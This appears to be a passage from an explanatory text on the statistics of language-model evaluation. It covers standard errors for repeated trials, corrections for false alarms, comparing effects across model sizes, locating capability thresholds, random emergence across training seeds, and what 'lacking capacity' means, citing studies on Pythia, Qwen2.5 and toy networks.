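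The number of attempts can also change how performance appears to depend on training compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted curves to Pythia models' results on school mathematics. With one attempt per problem, the fitted curve levelled off as compute increased, but with about 100 attempts it did not. A researcher should therefore choose the number of attempts per problem before comparing model sizes and use the same number for every model.

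At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely reply, so a yes-or-no item that it would get right in 30% of samples counts as a failure every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can bias the score.

### Repeated trials on the same items

The bound of 1.5% assumed 200 independent trials. Twenty items with ten replies each also make 200 trials, but replies to the same item tend to succeed or fail together. Miller divides the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

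variance of the average = (V + W/K)/n

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of replies to each. V measures how much the true success rate varies between items, and W measures how much replies to the same item vary. Increasing K reduces only the term containing W.

If the probability of the behaviour is spread evenly across items from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With one reply to each of 200 items, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. With ten replies to each of 20 items, it is 7.1 points, the same as with one reply to each of 50 items. Even unlimited replies to those 20 items would reduce it to just 6.5 points. Repeating items also weakens a zero result. If all ten replies to an item always agreed, 0 in 200 would be no more informative than 0 in 20, and the upper bound would be 14%.

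Different wordings of one item and several questions about one passage cause the same problem. On a reading-comprehension test, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with paraphrases by resampling whole questions, and cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors in language-model testing are 40% to 60% too small. These corrections need a reasonable number of items, and Bowyer and colleagues found that they still gave unreliable intervals on small tests. Writing more items is usually a better use of time than repeating the old ones, since even 8,000 runs of the contradiction screen, for example, would test only 40 contradictions.

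### Hits minus false alarms

In a screen with controls, the hit rate is the share of positive responses when the thing to detect is present. Subtracting the false-alarm rate removes the credit a model gets for saying "yes" to everything. In the contradiction screen, the difference is 2.5 percentage points for the small model and 77.5 for the larger one. A model that ignored the notes and said "yes" at any constant rate would average zero.

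The subtraction does not fully correct for a strong tendency to say "yes". The small model had 37 false alarms out of 40, so even if it had flagged every contradictory note, it would have beaten its control score by only 3 notes. With a pass mark of 12, it could not have passed whether or not it can detect contradictions.

A simple model makes this limit clearer. Suppose a language model detects a share d of the contradictions and says "yes" to everything else at a rate g. Its hit rate is d + (1 − d)g and its false-alarm rate is g, so the difference is

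hits − false alarms = d(1 − g)

For the small model, g is 0.925 and the difference is 0.025, or one note out of 40, which makes d one third. One note is too little evidence to conclude either that the model detected a third of the contradictions or that it detected none. Comparing the probability of "yes" on each note with the probability on its corrected copy would be more sensitive, and scores that place fewer demands of this kind on a model are one remedy for such failures.

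This is a ceiling effect, because the false alarms left almost no room for the score to improve. Floor and ceiling effects can also occur together. Hu and colleagues found that small models scored near-perfectly on easy items and close to zero on hard ones, and the average score hid both effects. It helps to try items of varied difficulty in a pilot and report easy and hard ones separately. The pilot should use different items from the final test, because choosing items by their results can create a gap between models by chance.

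### Comparing the effect at two sizes

Suppose a researcher now runs a bigger screen, with 200 contradictory notes and 200 controls, all independent. Both models say "yes" about half the time. The small model says "yes" 6 percentage points more often to the contradictory notes, and the larger model 12 points more often. The standard error of each effect is

√(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05

or 5 points. Dividing each effect by its standard error gives a z-score of 1.2 for the small model and 2.4 for the larger one. The usual cut-off for significance is 1.96, so it is tempting to report that the behaviour is absent in the small model and present in the larger one.

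But that claim is about the difference between the two effects, which is 6 points. Its standard error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points, so its z-score is 0.85. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +20 points, so the larger model's effect could be much bigger or somewhat smaller. The researcher needs to test the interaction between size and condition, meaning whether the difference between contradictory notes and controls varies between the models. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, trace this warning to Gelman and Stern, who showed in 2006 that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other.

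If every contradictory note has a corrected copy and both models read both versions, the researcher can calculate one number for each pair of notes:

d = (L₁ − L₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

L₁ is 1 if the larger model answers "yes" to the contradictory version and 0 otherwise, and L₀ scores its answer to the corrected version the same way. S₁ and S₀ are the corresponding scores for the small model. The average of d estimates the interaction, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs. If she repeats any trials, she averages the replies first so that each pair still counts once. Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison because the same items tend to be easy or hard for different models, and taking differences removes that shared variation.

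Miller's sample-size formula can be adapted to show how many pairs she needs:

n ≈ 7.85 s²/δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of d, which she can estimate from a pilot, and δ is the smallest interaction she wants to detect. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. In the example, where the answers are independent and close to 50% "yes", s is about 1. Detecting a 6-point interaction would take about 2,180 pairs. With 200 pairs, the smallest interaction she could expect to detect is about 20 points. Detecting the larger model's 12-point effect would take only about 270 contradictory notes and as many controls. This is why researchers often have enough data to show an effect in one model but not to show that the effect differs between two models.

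Whether an effect differs in size between the two models can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a hint raises the small model's success rate from 2% to 4% and the larger model's from 50% to 67%. The hint adds 2 percentage points for the small model and 17 for the larger one, but it roughly doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) for both. Either scale is acceptable, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

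### Fixing the analysis before the larger run

A researcher who runs ten independent analyses at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result even when there is no real effect. By the time she runs the larger model, she has seen the small model's results and can probably tell which choices would make a difference look bigger. She should therefore do as Xun did and decide before that run how to score replies, what to do with unreadable ones, how many items and attempts to use, when to stop sampling, and which comparison will decide the question. If the larger model's results suggest a better score, she can report it as an additional analysis, preferably with a check on new items.

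Six model sizes give 15 possible pairs to compare. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model scores, can correct for all 15 comparisons, including any that the researcher does not report.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds a check that compares two sets of replies from the same model. There is no true difference between them, so if the analysis often reports one, the standard errors are too small or something is wrong with the scoring. The paper also sets equivalence bounds in advance, the largest differences that still count as negligible. With bounds of ±5 percentage points, the researcher could claim that size made no important difference only if her confidence interval lay entirely within them. The interval from −8 to +20 extends beyond these bounds and includes zero, so she can claim neither that size mattered nor that it made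 no important difference.

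## Finding the size at which a behaviour appears

Suppose a model fails a screen at 1.5B parameters and a larger one passes at 7B. If both results would recur, they show only that the change happened somewhere between the two sizes for this test and this model family. They do not show that the behaviour needs 7 billion parameters, because a 2B model might have passed as well.

### A criterion, a family and a range

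A capability threshold is the size at which a behaviour passes a stated success criterion, within a stated model family and training recipe. The definition must include the family because, as Wei and colleagues point out, an ability does not always first appear at the same size. Better training data may produce it in a model with fewer parameters.

The criterion can matter just as much. Suppose a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as its size N increases:

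p(N) = 1 / (1 + (N₅₀/N)^β)

Here N₅₀ is the size at which the model succeeds half the time and β is the steepness of the rise. The size at which the success rate reaches q is then

N_q = N₅₀ · (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

If N₅₀ is 3B parameters and β is 2, the threshold is 1.5B for a criterion of 20% success, 3B for 50% and 6B for 80%. With a steeper curve, where β is 10, the same criteria give 2.6B, 3B and 3.4B. The choice of criterion can therefore move the threshold by a factor of four when an ability appears gradually, but it hardly matters when the ability appears suddenly.

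### Narrowing the range

If a 1.5B model fails the test and a 7B model passes, the next size to test is the geometric midpoint, √(1.5 × 7), or about 3.2B. Doubling a model's size usually matters more than adding a fixed number of parameters, so it makes sense to divide the range into equal ratios. The largest size in the original range is 4.7 times the smallest. Testing at 3.2B reduces that ratio to about 2.2 whether the model passes or fails, while testing at the ordinary midpoint, 4.25B, would reduce it to 2.8 after a pass or 1.6 after a fail.

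The next model to test is Qwen2.5 3B. If it passes, the threshold for this screen and family lies between 1.5B and 3B, and if it fails, between 3B and 7B. The search then has to stop because the family has no other sizes in either range.

This method assumes that the score crosses the pass mark only once. It also relies on single results near the threshold, where they are least dependable. A model whose true margin on the contradiction screen is exactly 12 notes will fail almost half the time, so a borderline result is worth repeating on new items. If the smaller models take little compute to run, testing every available size is better because it can reveal a dip that the midpoint method would miss.

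A good report of the result might read, "With a pass mark of 12 notes, the released Qwen2.5 models failed at 1.5B and passed at 3B and 7B." This gives the criterion, the model family and the size range, without generalising to all 3B models.

### Why two sizes cannot show a jump

Suppose a 1.5B model scores 10% and a 7B model scores 70%. The score might rise steadily with the logarithm of size, so a 3.2B model would score about 40%, or it might stay at 10% until 5B and then jump. Both possibilities fit the two measured scores.

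Two measures from the developers of BIG-Bench, which Zhao and colleagues also use, make this limit precise. Each starts with I, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and divides it by a typical step from one size to the next:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

A sudden jump in score gives low linearity and high breakthroughness, because one big step greatly raises the mean of the squared steps but barely affects their median. If five model sizes score 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70, every step is 15 points and both measures equal 4. If they score 10, 12, 13, 68 and 70, linearity falls to 2.2 and breakthroughness rises to 30. With only two sizes, the single step equals the whole gap between the scores, so both measures equal 1 for any increase.

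Testing a third model size helps, but it may not show whether the behaviour appears gradually or suddenly. If the 3.2B model scores 10%, the whole rise happens between 3.2B and 7B, and it could still be either.

### Three explanations for a jump

Many published curves look like jumps, and researchers disagree about why. Wei and colleagues argue that some abilities appear only past a certain size. On a BIG-Bench test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, rising at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models from three families with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

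There are plausible reasons for such a limit. A problem that takes a fixed number of sequential steps may need a model with at least about that many layers, and a model that answers from memory needs enough parameters to store the facts. Wei and colleagues also argue that a lack of partial credit cannot fully explain the jumps, since they also occur on classification tasks, where the model gives no long answer that could be partly right.

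The competing view is that the metric produces the jump, as in the exact-match calculation for a five-token answer. Some of the best evidence comes from Wei and colleagues themselves, who measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks with sharp jumps. Loss falls as a model gives the right answer more probability. It was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still close to chance, so these models were making progress that the accuracy score missed. However, the loss curves did not explain why accuracy started to rise at a particular size.

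A third explanation is chance. Most published curves use one training run at each size, because training is expensive. If runs of the same size can turn out very differently, a jump may just be a lucky run after several unlucky ones.

These explanations predict different results, so a researcher with enough compute can test them.

| Source of the jump | A continuous score | Many training runs at one size |
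|---|---|---|
| A minimum size for the ability | Jumps too | Nearly all fail below that size and pass above it |
| The metric | Rises gradually | Get similar scores |
| Chance in training | May fall into separate clusters | Some fail and some pass |

### Hundreds of runs at the same size

The last column of the table takes a lot of compute to fill in, which is why few people had tried. Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2026) made it practical by training very small models on simple tasks. At each size, they trained 200 models on addition and 250 on counting, changing only the random seed within each group. They varied the models' depth (the number of layers) separately from their width, which they set by the number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another.

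In the addition task, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers of 40 digits. They wrote their answers backwards and had hints that marked matching digits, both of which make the task easier to learn. In the counting task, the models had to count from one given number to another. They trained on sequences of at most 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60.

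At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer problems and one that did badly, with few runs in between. The shape of the curve of performance against model size therefore depended on which runs the researchers happened to pick. On the counting task, two seeds with the same data and settings gave different curves, one with a sudden jump and the other almost a straight line.

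The researchers then looked at all the addition runs and counted a run as successful if the model got more than 20% of the long sums right. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did their average accuracy, with one exception between two and three layers. But the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get a result close to the most common one, and so will usually see a jump.

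Exact-match scoring might have created the clusters, so the answers were also scored with a continuous measure, the loss on each answer's worst token, averaged over all answers. The clusters were still there. This is evidence against the view that the choice of metric explains every jump, at least on these tasks.

The results also support part of the argument for a minimum size. On the counting task, one-layer models of every width scored near-perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but none managed longer sequences. On addition, highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers or two attention heads. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only at a much larger size, and a curve drawn from single runs tends to show that larger size instead.

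The smallest size that can learn a skill may be well below the smallest size at which most training runs learn it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the share of runs that learn a skill is 0% at 1B, 20% at 2B, 45% at 4B and 75% at 8B. Of these sizes, 2B is the smallest that can learn the skill, but 8B is the smallest at which most runs do. With one run per size, the first pass comes at 2B 20% of the time, at 4B 36% of the time and at 8B 33% of the time. In the remaining 11% of cases, no model passes. Four researchers with their own training runs could therefore report four different results without any of them making a mistake.

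### How chance can imitate a threshold

The same reasoning applies to comparing two model sizes. Suppose 30% of small runs and 80% of large runs learn a skill, and a developer releases one model of each size.

| | Large model learns it | Large model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Small model learns it | 24% | 6% |
| Small model does not | 56% | 14% |

In this example, the larger size raises a model's chance of learning the skill from 30% to 80%. If one model of each size is tested, the small one fails and the larger one passes 56% of the time, and the reverse happens only 6% of the time. The most likely result therefore looks like a threshold between the two sizes. There is no hard threshold, though, because some small models do learn the skill, so it would be wrong to conclude from this result that a model of the smaller size cannot learn it.

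More test items would measure the released small model more precisely, but they would give no information about the other models that the same recipe could have produced. Learning about those takes many more training runs. If ten small models all fail, the true share that would succeed could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as the upper bound for a score of zero. Most researchers have only one model per size, so they should write that "the released 1.5B model failed" and avoid the broader claim that 1.5B models fail.

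### The same test on Qwen2.5

Very small models that add numbers may be a poor guide to language models. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran the Qwen2.5 experiment described in the discussion of scoring, in which they partly randomised models that were already trained and then trained them further. When the training text was 10% MMLU questions and 90% news, the 0.5B runs split into two clusters but the 1.5B runs did not.

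In this experiment, the smallest model that reliably learned the task depended on the proportion of MMLU questions in the training data. At 10% it was the 1.5B model, and above 20% it was the 0.5B model. Most of the 0.5B runs scored near zero with 5% MMLU questions, but all of them reached about the guessing rate or better with more than 20%. The 1.5B model went through the same stages at much lower proportions.

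In a statistical test, the runs' loss on MMLU answers showed two clusters (p < 0.001), but their loss on the training text as a whole showed none. A developer who watched only the loss on the training text would not have seen that the runs differed so much on MMLU.

All the runs of one size in this experiment shared the layers that Alibaba had already trained, so the results cannot show how much complete training runs would differ from one another. Those layers probably still held much of the information from that training, so the low-scoring runs may have lost only the ability to answer in the expected format. None of the runs fully recovered the original model's score.

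The researchers also trained the larger model for longer, with five passes through the data for the 1.5B model and two for the 0.5B model. The larger model may have been more reliable partly because it had more training. This weakens the comparison as evidence about size, though the clusters at 0.5B are still good evidence that chance matters.

Another of their experiments avoids these problems because they trained the models from scratch. The models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog that can't bark can swim" into "Can the dog that can't bark swim?" A model that simply moves the first auxiliary verb to the front gets this wrong. The training questions fitted both that rule and the correct one, while the test questions fitted only the correct one. With the training mixture used to compare sizes, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Most models with six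 layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. A researcher who trained only one six-layer model and got a zero would have reported that the larger model had lost an ability, even though most six-layer models did better than the three-layer ones.

### When an ability appears during training

Chance can also affect when a model learns something. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They used ten training runs of each size, each with a different seed and 154 checkpoints over 143,000 training steps.

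In one task, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then the numbers from 1 to 8, so the correct continuation was 9. The researchers counted the ability as present if 9 was the model's most likely next token. They then looked for the first checkpoint that met this criterion.

All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters had learned the task by the end of training. At smaller sizes, only some runs learned it. The successful runs learned it at widely different times, though earlier on average in larger models. Three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list, showed broadly the same pattern. The probability of the right token, a continuous score, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

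A small model that fails at the end of training may have been large enough to learn the task but had a slow run. The size at which a behaviour appears depends on how long the developer trained the models, because a longer run gives each model more time to learn the task.

Baherwani and colleagues also examined what changed inside the models. An attention head's pattern determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. Before the models could do the number task, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another attended to the token to copy.

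To test whether these patterns mattered, the researchers reran the prompt on the last checkpoint before the ability appeared, replacing one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the next checkpoint and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They did this for each head and selected the 16 with the largest effect on the right answer. When they replaced the patterns of all 16 together, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could. This suggests that the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns but already had most of the other mechanisms the task required.

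This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it has limits. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on one prompt and then measured the combined effect on the same prompt, which will make the effect look larger than it would on a new prompt. They also took the patterns from a model that had already learned the task, so the experiment cannot show that the earlier checkpoint would soon have learned them. The two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart, and nobody has shown that the same replacement would work in a model that had failed to learn the task by the end of training.

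The main results come from one prompt per task. When the researchers tried several copying prompts on the 410M models, the ability appeared at different times for different prompts. Their analysis of models that solved every prompt includes only seven of the ten runs. All the models have fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks are simple, so it is unclear whether harder abilities in larger models appear in the same way.

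Another experiment in the paper separates the difficulty of finding a solution from the difficulty of carrying it out. A one-layer model read 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether a particular set of eight earlier digits contained an odd or even number of ones. After 10,000 training steps it had made almost no progress. When the researchers trained the same kind of model with its attention nudged towards the right digits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps, so the first model had also had enough parameters to do it.

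Input length also mattered. In a task where each new digit depended only on three neighbouring digits in the previous row, models learned easily when the rows were short. With rows of 512 digits, they made no progress in 10,000 training steps, although the rule was just as simple. Longer items in a behavioural screen might raise the model size at which a behaviour appears for a similar reason, but this extrapolates from training on artificial data.

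### Scores that fall before they rise

The midpoint method finds a single crossing, but some scores fall with size before they rise, or rise and then fall. Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy on their counting task fell and then recovered as they made models wider at a fixed depth. Among the runs that scored at least 50%, accuracy improved throughout. The average dipped because fewer runs succeeded at the middle widths.

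A tempting wrong answer can produce a similar curve. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. They scored each answer as

score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the right option's share of the probability given to all the options. A perfect answer scores 0. A model that guesses evenly among four options scores −0.56, while one that gives the right option only 10% scores −0.81. A model that is confidently wrong therefore does worse than one that knows nothing.

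In one example, the models had to choose which way heat does not flow. The smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would have been correct without the "not", and 0.18 to the correct one. A very small model may not process the question well enough to make this mistake, a medium-sized one may answer as if the "not" were absent, and a large one may take the "not" into account.

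Wu and Lo sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. Scores on the hardest questions fell with training compute and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. At first, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. The average then rose sharply from about the point where scores on the easy questions started to rise for the second time. A flat average can hide large changes in both directions, which is another reason to report easy and hard items separately.

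The way they sorted the questions may have created part of this pattern, though. They used the scores of the models below the threshold to decide which questions were hard, and then plotted the scores of those same models. Very small models spread their probability fairly evenly across the options, so their scores hardly differ between questions. Somewhat larger models more often put most of their probability on one option. Questions where that option happens to be right end up in the easy group and the others in the hard group, so the scores of the two groups will move apart to some extent even if luck played a large part. Sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting the scores of the other half would be safer.

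Wu and Lo also used the two trends to forecast performance above the threshold from models below it, and their forecasts were better than those from a standard S-shaped curve. But they had located the threshold by eye, on a graph that included the larger models. A researcher who has only small models would not know how close the threshold was.

A larger model can also do worse than a smaller one because its extra layers make a solution harder to find. On an easier version of the binary-digit task, Baherwani and colleagues found that one-layer models reliably succeeded, while models with 8 or 12 layers could not solve it within 10,000 steps. The task was artificial and suited a single layer, and more layers helped on their other task.

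### The same test in different families

Even a well-measured threshold may apply only to the model family in which it was measured. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did little better than chance, while PaLM did better with only 62 billion. PaLM also took less compute to train than the other two. Its training data included more text in other languages and more computer code than LaMDA's, and it represented numbers differently. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered.

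In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list that assigned a task to each of several people or things, then asked which task one of them had. They lengthened the list until accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy on a single assignment.

| Family | Sizes | List length at which accuracy fell below halfway |
|---|---|---|
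| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, 24, 16 |

If the criterion is a list length of at least 10, Qwen2.5 has a threshold between 0.5B and 1.5B, and Pythia has none up to 12B. If the criterion is at least 20, Qwen2.5-3B passes but the 7B model fails. A researcher who tested only the smallest and largest of these Qwen models would see both fail and have no reason to test the sizes between them.

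The study is a company preprint still under review, and its results are less clear-cut than the table makes them look. The test could not measure list lengths above 24, so the 3B model's true limit may be higher. In a finer version of the test, run on models of up to 3B, capacity rose with model size N roughly as N^0.82 across 11 models, five of them Pythia models. After allowing for size, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between older and newer training recipes, though only three of the 11 models were recent. The coarseness of the first test may partly explain Pythia's flat row.

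Treating models from the same family as independent can easily overstate the evidence, because they share much of their data and design. Across the full set, recent models had a median list length of 16 and older ones a median of 3. The p-value for this difference is about 0.0005 when each model is counted separately. With families as the unit of comparison, it is 0.012, which is still significant but much weaker evidence.

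Estimates can be very uncertain even within one well-studied family. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) estimates the size above which gains in reasoning stop coming at the expense of truthfulness. For Pythia, tested at eight sizes, the estimate is 3.5B parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9B to 13.4B. Across families, the estimates range from 0.12B to 7B. Even these figures are tentative, because the paper is a single-author preprint that claims much more than its data support.

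### Is there a reasoning threshold at 1.6 billion parameters?

In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) report a "critical parameter threshold" of about 1.6 billion, above which language models reason much better. They tested 23 models from six families on 1,221 five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The prompt included seven worked examples, and the models had to reason in writing before they answered.

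The clearest jump is between GPT-2 XL, which has 1.54 billion parameters and scored 19.57%, and StableLM 2, which has 1.64 billion and scored 43.00%. With this many questions, the gap is far too large to be sampling error, but StableLM 2 is only 7% larger. Changes in data and training methods are a much more likely explanation than the extra 100 million parameters. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and its developers trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text. StableLM 2 came out about five years later, and its training data included several large web collections as well as code and mathematics.

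A fair test would compare models of the same family above and below 1.6 billion parameters, but only two of these families, OpenELM and SmolLM2, have models on both sides. All the GPT-2 models and the single TinyLlama model are below that size, and all the StableLM 2 and Gemma 2 models are above it. OpenELM goes up to 3 billion parameters, and Hsiao and Dutta name it as an exception to the jump.

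The answer format also affected the scores. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 4.18%, when random guesses would have scored about 20%. For that model and three others, the scoring program failed to find an answer in more than 200 replies and counted these as wrong. StableLM 2 was one of the four, so the problem was not limited to models below the supposed threshold. A better scoring method might have raised StableLM 2's score even further.

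Hsiao and Dutta also tested formal logic and found different thresholds. On proof by cases, they point to a gap between a GPT-2 model of about 0.8 billion parameters, which solved none, and a 1.1-billion-parameter OpenELM model, which solved 53%. But their results also include a 270-million-parameter OpenELM model that solved 41%. On proof by contradiction, GPT-2 XL solved none, while another 270-million-parameter OpenELM model solved 11%. In both cases, the smaller model did better and came from a newer family.

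The prompts also differed. GPT-2 models can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, so their prompts in the logic tests had three worked examples instead of the eight used for the other models. Hsiao and Dutta also found that further training on such problems greatly improved some of the smallest models on some kinds of proof, which would be hard to explain if 1.6 billion parameters were a strict minimum.

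SmolLM2 is the only family in the study that could support the claim, and it has no models between 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. If the larger of these passes the test and the smaller fails, the threshold for that family could be anywhere between the two sizes, which differ by a factor of almost five. The next size to test would be about 800 million parameters.

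## What it means to say the small model lacked capacity

Narrowing down the model size at which a behaviour appears does not explain why smaller models fail. The usual explanation is that they lack capacity, but people use that phrase for at least four different claims.

### Four claims under one name

| Claim about the small model | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Representational limit: no setting of its weights could do the task | A mathematical argument about what a model of that size can compute or store | A model of the same size and design does the task, even if it trained on nothing else |
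| Data-mix failure: some setting could do the task, but training on this mix of data does not find it | The same model learns the task when it makes up more of the mix | The model still fails when the task makes up most of the mix |
| Undertraining: the model needed more steps on the same mix | The model learns the task when the run continues | The score stays flat through a much longer run |
| Hidden skill: the model learned the skill, but the test did not bring it out | The model passes a less demanding form of the test | The model fails every fair form of the test |

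Experiments can rule out a representational limit but can hardly prove one. Even if a hundred training runs fail, weights that solve the task may still exist, as with the one-layer model in Baherwani and colleagues' binary-digit task. The minimum capacity that Zhao and colleagues measured over hundreds of seeds comes closer to a proof, but it also depends on how they trained the models.

A larger model's success does little to separate the four claims, because each of them predicts it. A larger model can represent more, has more room for everything in its training mix, usually needs fewer examples to learn something, and tends to do better on demanding tests. Its success counts against some explanations that are not in the table. It shows that the test can be passed and, if both models trained on the same data, that the data contained enough to learn the skill. If the larger model trained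 on different data, as Gemma 7B did, the small model's data may have lacked the necessary examples.

### Loss that more data cannot remove

The best recent case for a capacity explanation comes from Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. (This is a different team from the one that rated emotional support in Qwen models.) They start from a standard formula for a model's average loss on text:

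L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term, A/N^α, shrinks as the model grows, and the third, B/D^β, shrinks as the training data grows. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to real training runs, and Huang and colleagues give α as about 0.46 and β as about 0.51. With unlimited data the third term disappears, but the second remains, and only a larger model can reduce it.

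They use this to define two kinds of advantage. Let L_C be a model's loss when it trains on the amount of data that makes the best use of its compute, and L_∞ its loss with unlimited data. The larger model's advantage is "learnable via data scaling" if the small model is behind at first but would overtake with enough data:

L_C(small) > L_C(large), but L_∞(small) < L_C(large)

It is "learnable via model scaling" if the small model would stay behind by more than some small amount ε, however much data it had:

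L_∞(small) − L_C(large) > ε

The formula also shows how much larger the larger model has to be. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when B/D^β equals α/β times A/N^α. The larger model's loss above L₀ is then (1 + α/β) times its own A/N^α. The small model can never catch up if the ratio of the two sizes is greater than

(1 + α/β)^(1/α)

which is about 4 with these exponents. The next table sets the small model's loss with unlimited data to 1.

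| Model and training data | Loss above L₀ |
|---|---|
| Small model, best use of compute | 1.90 |
| Small model, unlimited data | 1.00 |
| Model twice as large, best use of compute | 1.38 |
| Model ten times as large, best use of compute | 0.66 |

The small model's loss starts 1.24 above that of the model ten times its size, and more data could remove at most 0.90 of that gap, leaving 0.34. With enough data, though, the small model would reach a lower loss than the model twice its size. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* therefore overstates the limit when it reports that a small model never reaches a large one's loss, whatever the amount of data.

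Huang and colleagues reach their conclusion differently, by giving L_C its own exponent of 0.34. The formula does not support this, since it gives L_C and L_∞ the same exponent, α. The conclusion still holds, but the factor of 4 is only as reliable as the fitted exponents, and would be about 10 if both were 0.3. Huang and colleagues also warn that the formula may not hold with unlimited data, a case nobody can check.

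By this argument, a much larger model can probably do something that a small one would never learn from the same training mix. But L is an average over all text, so the formula cannot show whether noticing contradictions, for example, is one of the things the small model would never learn.

### Which skills a small model leaves out

To find out what a small model fails to learn, Huang and colleagues built a toy problem. A simple network had to learn 32 regression tasks at once, each with its own set of features. All the tasks had to share one hidden layer of N units, so N limited how many features the network could keep. The researchers proved that the lowest average loss comes from keeping the N features with the highest utility:

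utility = how often the task appears × the strength of the feature

The strength of a feature is how much of the task's correct output depends on it. Suppose a network trains on three tasks, and in each task the features have strengths 1, 0.25, 0.11 and so on. The utilities of the first three features are then:

| Task and its share of the examples | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
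|---|---|---|---|
| Common, 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.089 |
| Less common, 14% | 0.14 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| Rare, 6% | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

A network with four units keeps the features with utilities 0.80, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.089. It uses three units on the common task and none on the rare one. A fifth unit would go to the rare task's first feature. That feature needs only one unit, although a researcher who compared the two networks might conclude that the rare task needs five. If the rare task's share rose to 10% and the common task's fell to 76%, the four-unit network would learn the rare task's first feature instead of the common task's third, because their utilities would be 0.10 and 0.084.

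Complex tasks are also at a disadvantage because their strength is spread over many features, so each feature has low utility. A small model can therefore learn a rarer, simpler task instead of a frequent but complex one.

The trained networks closely matched these predictions. Huang and colleagues extended the runs from 100,000 steps to a million at six widths from 8 to 256 units, to check that the narrow networks were not just undertrained. The tasks that the networks had not learned after 100,000 steps were still not learned after a million.

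### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes where training ends up. The researchers also looked at how a narrow network loses a rare task along the way. In the simplest case, a single unit serves two unrelated tasks. An example of the rare task turns the unit slightly towards that task, and each example of the common task turns it back. If the unit starts out almost fully devoted to the common task, the share of the rare-task signal left after G common examples is about

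e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, 37% is left after 50 common examples and 2% after 200. If the next rare example comes after that, the unit has to start almost from the beginning.

A wider network avoids forgetting the rare task because it can learn the common tasks well and still have units left over. Once learned, the common tasks produce only weak updates, which no longer erase what the network has learned about the rare one. A rare feature can displace a common one, but only if it has higher utility. In a narrow network, forgetting the rare task lowers the average loss, so it is not a fault in the training method.

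Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the timing of the rare examples without changing their total number. They withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on. Every network saw the same number of rare examples, so a lack of examples does not explain why the narrow ones failed.

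### The same test in language models

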